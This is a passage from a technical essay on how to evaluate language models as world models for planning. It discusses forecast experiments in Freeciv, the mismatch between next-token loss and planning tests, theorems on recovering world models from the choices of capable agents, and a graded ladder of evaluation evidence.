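Ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but in this setting all eleven would have had a higher capture score by always predicting no effect. Models with better ordinary forecasts did not always predict effects better. GLM-5.3 had the best ordinary forecasts, but Gemma, whose ordinary forecasts were much worse, was almost twice as good at predicting the direction of effects.

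Li, Yu and colleagues attribute the weakness to overreaction, since most models changed their forecasts about as much after a placebo as after a real edit. Some of that change could be ordinary variation between two answers to the same question, which a tester could measure by asking for the unedited forecast twice. GPT-5.6 Sol's capture score rose from −0.60 to 0.13 when it had the expert system's tools and manual, which suggests that much of the weakness is fixable.

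The experiment does not show whether the models fail to distinguish observing a value from setting it. They might instead lack information about how Freeciv works. To test these explanations, a tester could compare forecasts for a civilization that earned its gold with forecasts for one that received the same amount through an edit. The forecasts should differ because only earned gold is evidence of a strong economy.

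In a further experiment, four of the models advised an agent playing the game, and the researchers compared the resulting plans with plans that only the agent itself had reviewed. Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol raised the game score by 1.40 points and advice from Opus 5 raised it by 1.28, while advice from Kimi K3 lowered it by 0.66. Kimi made better ordinary forecasts than either of the other two and had a higher combined score for intervention forecasts than Sol, so neither measure predicted which advice would be useful. The ranking of the four advisers did match their ability to infer hidden facts, such as a rival's aggressiveness. Four advisers are too few to establish a rule, but such hidden facts can also make the outcome of a recorded action a misleading guide to the effect of choosing that action.

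## Where planning criteria do not fit next-token prediction

A sequence predictor can fail a planning test because it predicts badly, but it can also fail even when it predicts well, because the test measures something it wasn't trained to do. This mismatch has several sources, and a tester who knows them can still learn from most of the failures.

### Legal moves that never occur in the data

Log loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If the data contain only shortest routes, the best possible predictor gives zero probability to every other route, including legal ones. But Vafa and colleagues count a model as having learned the street map only if, after every legal history, it gives positive probability to every legal turn and to no others.

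Suppose every recorded driver heading for the station turns east at a certain corner, although turning south is also legal. A perfect predictor gives east a probability of 1 and has no loss there. To pass a test that requires a probability of at least 0.01 for each legal turn, it would have to predict these drivers less accurately. Lowering the probability of east to 0.99 adds −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, to its loss at each such corner, and about 0.3 nats over a trip with 30 of them.

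The model's predictions after the turn south are even less certain. No record contains that history, so the loss on the records does not depend on what the model predicts next. Two models with the same perfect loss can generalize differently, so that one continues sensibly from the detour while the other predicts a route into the river. A planner may well need predictions for that detour.

The test result is still useful to someone who wants a map, because it shows that this model is not one, whether or not its training went well. Gaps in the training data also account for less of the failure than they seem to. Suppose two histories are each the start of a shortest route and have reached the same corner with the same destination. The rest of a shortest route is itself a shortest route, so, unless two routes tie, a perfect predictor continues both histories in the same way, and a model that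 treats them differently has made a prediction error. Training on random walks removes most of the gaps, because the walks can include any legal turn, but the taxi model trained on them still failed half of its compression pairs.

A tester can tell the two explanations apart by giving the same test to the process that generated the data, here a program that finds shortest routes. If that program fails too, better prediction would not help a model pass.

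### Tests that need a reward

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation relative to a set of policies and a task, which includes a reward function and a discount factor. Ordinary text doesn't come with a reward function or a discount factor, so the question of whether a language model ranks two policies in the wrong order has no answer until someone supplies them.

The answer then depends on what they supply. The paper points out that with a discount factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts, so each policy's return is the same under every transition model. This also holds if neither the reward nor any policy in the set depends on the state. In either case, even a model that predicts nonsense ranks the policies correctly.

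Ordinary rewards can also change the test result. Suppose a model of the kitchen game predicts that the key is in the drawer when it is under the doormat. If the reward is for opening the garden door, the model wrongly ranks searching the drawer above lifting the doormat. If the reward is for keeping the drawer shut, the same model, with the same log loss, ranks the two actions correctly. A test that uses a reward therefore evaluates the model only for one task.

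Users often want to know how well a model supports planning for a particular reward. A tester who wants a more general verdict can use many rewards. In a world with a finite number of visible states, the tester can reward one state at a time, so that a policy's value is the expected discounted number of visits to that state. Suppose a model gets all these values right, from every starting state, for policies that between them try every action in every state. If the discount factor is above 0, all the model's transition probabilities must then be correct. Passing this test therefore requires exact prediction, which no realistic model achieves, so the tester again has to decide which errors matter.

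### Agent and environment in one stream of text

In a record with marked actions, the logarithm of the text's probability has two parts:

ln P(record) = Σ ln P(action | history) + Σ ln P(observation | history, action)

The first sum scores the model as a policy and the second scores it as a transition model. A model that loses 2 nats on actions and 8 on observations has the same total loss as one that loses 8 on actions and 2 on observations, even though the second model is the better simulator.

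Zhu says that next-token training can also teach inverse dynamics, which means inferring an action from the observations before and after it. In "She was outside at last. The key had been under the doormat", the result comes before its explanation, so predicting the second sentence from the first requires inferring backwards. A planner needs to predict forwards, from actions to their results.

In most text, the boundary between agent and environment also depends on whose decisions the planner is making. When a buyer and a seller exchange emails, the seller's message is an action for the seller and an observation for the buyer. A score for predicting the "environment" would therefore include that message only if the planner is making the buyer's decisions.

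However, a test only needs a stated boundary between agent and environment, even if other boundaries would be equally valid. The developer of a shopping assistant can treat the seller's messages as the environment, mark them in the logs and calculate the loss on them alone. The developer of a sales assistant can do the same with the buyer's messages. Each score applies only to the role it was calculated for, and text that nobody can divide into roles cannot be given a planning score.

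### The limiting case in which the standards meet

A value-equivalent model does not have to predict observations. MuZero's original training does not require such predictions, although its learned model turned out to be only roughly value equivalent. Conversely, a predictor with low loss may lead to bad plans, as model A did for the delivery robot. Yu and colleagues say that a globally accurate model is sufficient for planning but not necessary, and that a model with limited capacity cannot be globally accurate.

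The two standards meet when a model gives the exact probability of the next observation for every possible history and every action that someone could set there. The probability of a whole run under a policy is the product, over all steps, of

P(action | history) × P(observation | history, do(action)).

The policy determines the first factor and the model supplies the second. If the second factor is always exact, the model assigns every run its true probability. It therefore assigns every policy its true expected return, provided the reward can be calculated from the run. Such a model is value equivalent for any set of policies, never reverses their order and has no exploitation gap.

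A perfect loss on held-out records is a weaker result because it does not cover unrecorded histories or, as in the two-box example, actions that the planner itself sets.

Models with equal predictive scores can also differ in internal structure. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained transformers and recurrent networks on random walks towards a target. The best prediction depends only on the walker's position relative to the target and the time left. Both reached the lowest possible loss, but only the transformers represented this state in a separate stage before turning it into a prediction. Teoh and colleagues also found a difference between transformers. All their taxi models chose a legal turn every time on the next-token test, but the maps reconstructed from their routes were not equally consistent. The map from the model trained with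 NextLat had few false streets, and most of them were local. A researcher who wants to extract a state for a planner therefore cannot tell from the loss alone whether the model represents it in a convenient form.

### Planner, prompt and parser

The success rate of a planner that uses a language world model also depends on the prompt, the parser, the success check and the planner's search budget. Yu and colleagues call this kind of evidence "entangled" and recommend fixing the optimiser, the data and the computing budget when comparing models. That makes the comparison fair, but the result may not hold for another planner.

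The tester therefore also needs to vary the other components while keeping the model fixed. These invented results show success in a text game with two search budgets. In the last row, the planner tries its plans in a copy of the real game, so its predictions are perfect.

| Source of predictions | Short search | Long search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model G | 40% | 70% |
| Model H | 50% | 60% |
| Copy of the real game | 60% | 90% |

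Model H is better with a short search and model G with a long one, so neither is better for planning in both cases. The last row shows the planner's results with perfect predictions. With a short search, the planner still fails 40 per cent of the time. Using model G's predictions instead lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points with either search, while using model H's lowers it by 10 points with the short search and 30 with the long one.

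The prompt needs a similar check. If five equivalent wordings change model G's success rate by 15 points, a 5-point lead over model H from one wording is weak evidence that G is better. To check the parser, the tester can run it on real observations whose facts are known, so that any errors come from the parser and not the model.

Someone deciding whether to deploy the whole system may not need this breakdown, because the combined success rate already measures the system they would use. The breakdown matters when a developer credits the result to the world model or wants to use that model with another planner.

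### What a capable agent reveals about its environment

If planning well required an accurate world model, a tester could infer that a successful planner has one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind. The result bears on an old dispute in robotics. Rodney Brooks argued that an agent could behave intelligently without an internal model because the world is its own best model.

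Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state, the transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. The agent has to meet each subgoal now, at the next step or eventually. The depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
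- The agent always chooses the same action for the same history and goal. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Someone who can observe the agent's choices can then estimate the probability p of any transition, with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method gives the agent a series of choices between two bets. Suppose a stiff door opens on 60 per cent of attempts, and the agent can shut it and try again.

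1. The tester sets a goal that the agent can meet in two ways. It can step left, after which the door must open at most r times in the next ten attempts. Or it can step right, after which the door must open more than r times.
2. The agent cannot influence how often the door opens, so a perfect agent picks the more likely outcome. Its first step reveals which one that is.
3. The tester repeats this for different values of r. At r = 5, the chance of at most five openings is 0.37, so the agent steps right. At r = 6, the chance of at most six openings is 0.62, so it steps left.
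4. This switch shows that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.55 and 0.65. With 100 attempts instead of ten, the range would be about one percentage point wide.

An imperfect agent may choose the wrong bet when the two chances are close, which widens the range. Each attempt counts as two subgoals, trying the door and getting the result, and the first step counts as another, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. For the door, with δ = 0.1, the error bound on the probability is about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001. Even with δ = 0.9, the bound is about 0.02 at the greater depth. The bound is less useful for rare events. With δ = 0.1 and depth 101, the bound for a transition with probability 0.001 is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability.

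Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must meet immediately after its first action, its choices reveal nothing useful about the transition probabilities. Their main theorem gives no useful bound for goals with a single subgoal. A taxi model that always reaches its destination has met one subgoal, "eventually arrive", so the theorem does not imply that it contains a map.

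They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents trained on different amounts of random experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the method can work with agents that fail at some goals, at least in a small world.

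*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments where the agent sees only part of the state, and to agents that choose at random. For random agents, the extension requires δ to be below one half. For example, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two bets on the door wins half the time, whatever the door's probability. This is always at least half the best possible chance, so the agent satisfies δ = 0.5 without knowing anything about the door.

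*World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when a tester has verified an agent on only a small set of goals, the agent's behaviour guarantees accurate estimates for only some of the transitions. This narrower result is more relevant to a language agent that has passed a few benchmarks.

None of these theorems covers a predictor as such, because they assume success at goals, which low log loss does not guarantee. A user can prompt a language model to pursue goals and measure how often it succeeds. If it meets a theorem's conditions, that theorem applies to the resulting agent in that environment. The theorem then establishes that someone could reconstruct a model of the environment from the agent's choices, but not that the agent plans with one. An agent that knows its environment well can also fail the conditions because it plans badly.

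The reconstructed model gives the effects of the agent's actions, but when two parts of the state change together, it may not show which causes the other. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be optimal for every goal in a fixed environment without this knowledge, but needs it to adapt to changed environments.

### Evidence that matches the declared use

Yu and colleagues argue that a world model's intended use should determine how it is evaluated. They list six uses: prediction, policy evaluation, planning, policy optimisation, synthetic data and representation. For models of the physical world, they arrange the evidence on a ladder from L0 to L7.

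| Level | Question | Typical evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0, visual plausibility | Does the output look realistic? | Image quality, human preference |
| L1, logged-future prediction | Does it match held-out recordings? | Error in pixels or latent states |
| L2, semantic alignment | Does it fit the instruction and the scene? | Scores from a judge model |
| L3, physical plausibility | Does it obey physics and geometry? | Checks of contact, depth and permanence |
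| L4, action controllability | Do different actions have the right effects? | Several actions tried from one history |
| L5, outcome fidelity | Does it predict reward and success accurately? | Value error, calibration |
| L6, policy evaluation | Does it rank fixed policies correctly? | Rank correlation |
| L7, planning utility | Does using it improve real decisions? | Policy improvement, exploitation gap |

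By this standard, held-out log loss, an L1 measure, is enough for a language model offered only as a predictor of text. Offering the same model as an environment for training agents requires L7 evidence, and Yu and colleagues advise adding evidence from L4 to L6 to show what the model itself contributed. They suggest L4 as the minimum for any model meant for decisions, because a model that responds wrongly to actions cannot be used to compare them.

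The order of the levels is only a rough guide to the strength of the evidence. The levels mix several distinctions, such as whether actions are recorded or chosen and whether policies are fixed or optimised, so a model can do poorly at L1 and well at L7. Tests of whether a model merges equivalent histories have no level of their own. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a profile of results instead of one number.

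For benchmarks that need a single score, Yu and colleagues propose one that is zero unless the model passes thresholds at L4, L5 and L6. In their example for tabletop robots, the model must rank at least 75 per cent of policy pairs correctly, and L7 has a weight of 0.4 while the other three levels have 0.2 each. Suppose a model scores 0.8 at L4 and L5 and 0.9 at L7. If its ranking accuracy is 0.76, its total is 0.83, but if its accuracy is 0.74, the total is zero. The rule prevents good-looking output from compensating for bad decisions, but it also makes the total very sensitive to small measurement errors. Yu and colleagues describe the thresholds as illustrative and advise fixing them in advance.

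### The case for general predictive measures

The best argument for general measures is that developers often do not know how people will use a model. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model can support good policies for any well-defined objective, without further interaction. Passing a value test for one task does not show that a model can support good policies for other tasks, including those that a language model's developer never considered but its users bring.

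Predictive measures also take less work and give steadier results, because every model can be scored on the same held-out records, while a planning test needs many real runs. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that returns measured on real robots vary widely, that ranking scores are unstable when the policies are few or similar, and that developers can overfit to a public planning benchmark. Declaring a use can also introduce bias, because a developer who has already seen the results can choose the use that suits the model.

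Yu and colleagues accept predictive scores as a substitute for measuring planning success where someone has shown that the two track each other, but they object to assuming it. They cite two robotics benchmarks. WorldArena found that models ranked differently on perceptual quality than on usefulness, and RoboWM-Bench found that video quality did not reliably predict whether a robot could carry out the task shown. These results are stronger evidence against judging models by appearance than against using log loss, which penalizes a model for every wrong probability. But Lu and colleagues' planning experiments suggest that numerical prediction error is also only a partial substitute.

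*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* takes the position that predictive performance is necessary for efficient planning but not sufficient for safe planning. The first claim is too strong if it means predicting every observation, because a model can ignore an irrelevant advertisement and still plan perfectly. But when a general-purpose model's future tasks are unknown, nobody can say in advance which observations are irrelevant, so broad predictive accuracy is a reasonable way to choose which models to test for planning. It is a better guide if the tester chooses the actions instead of taking them from records. The measure still needs no reward, but it then covers actions that a planner might take and the recorded agents did not.
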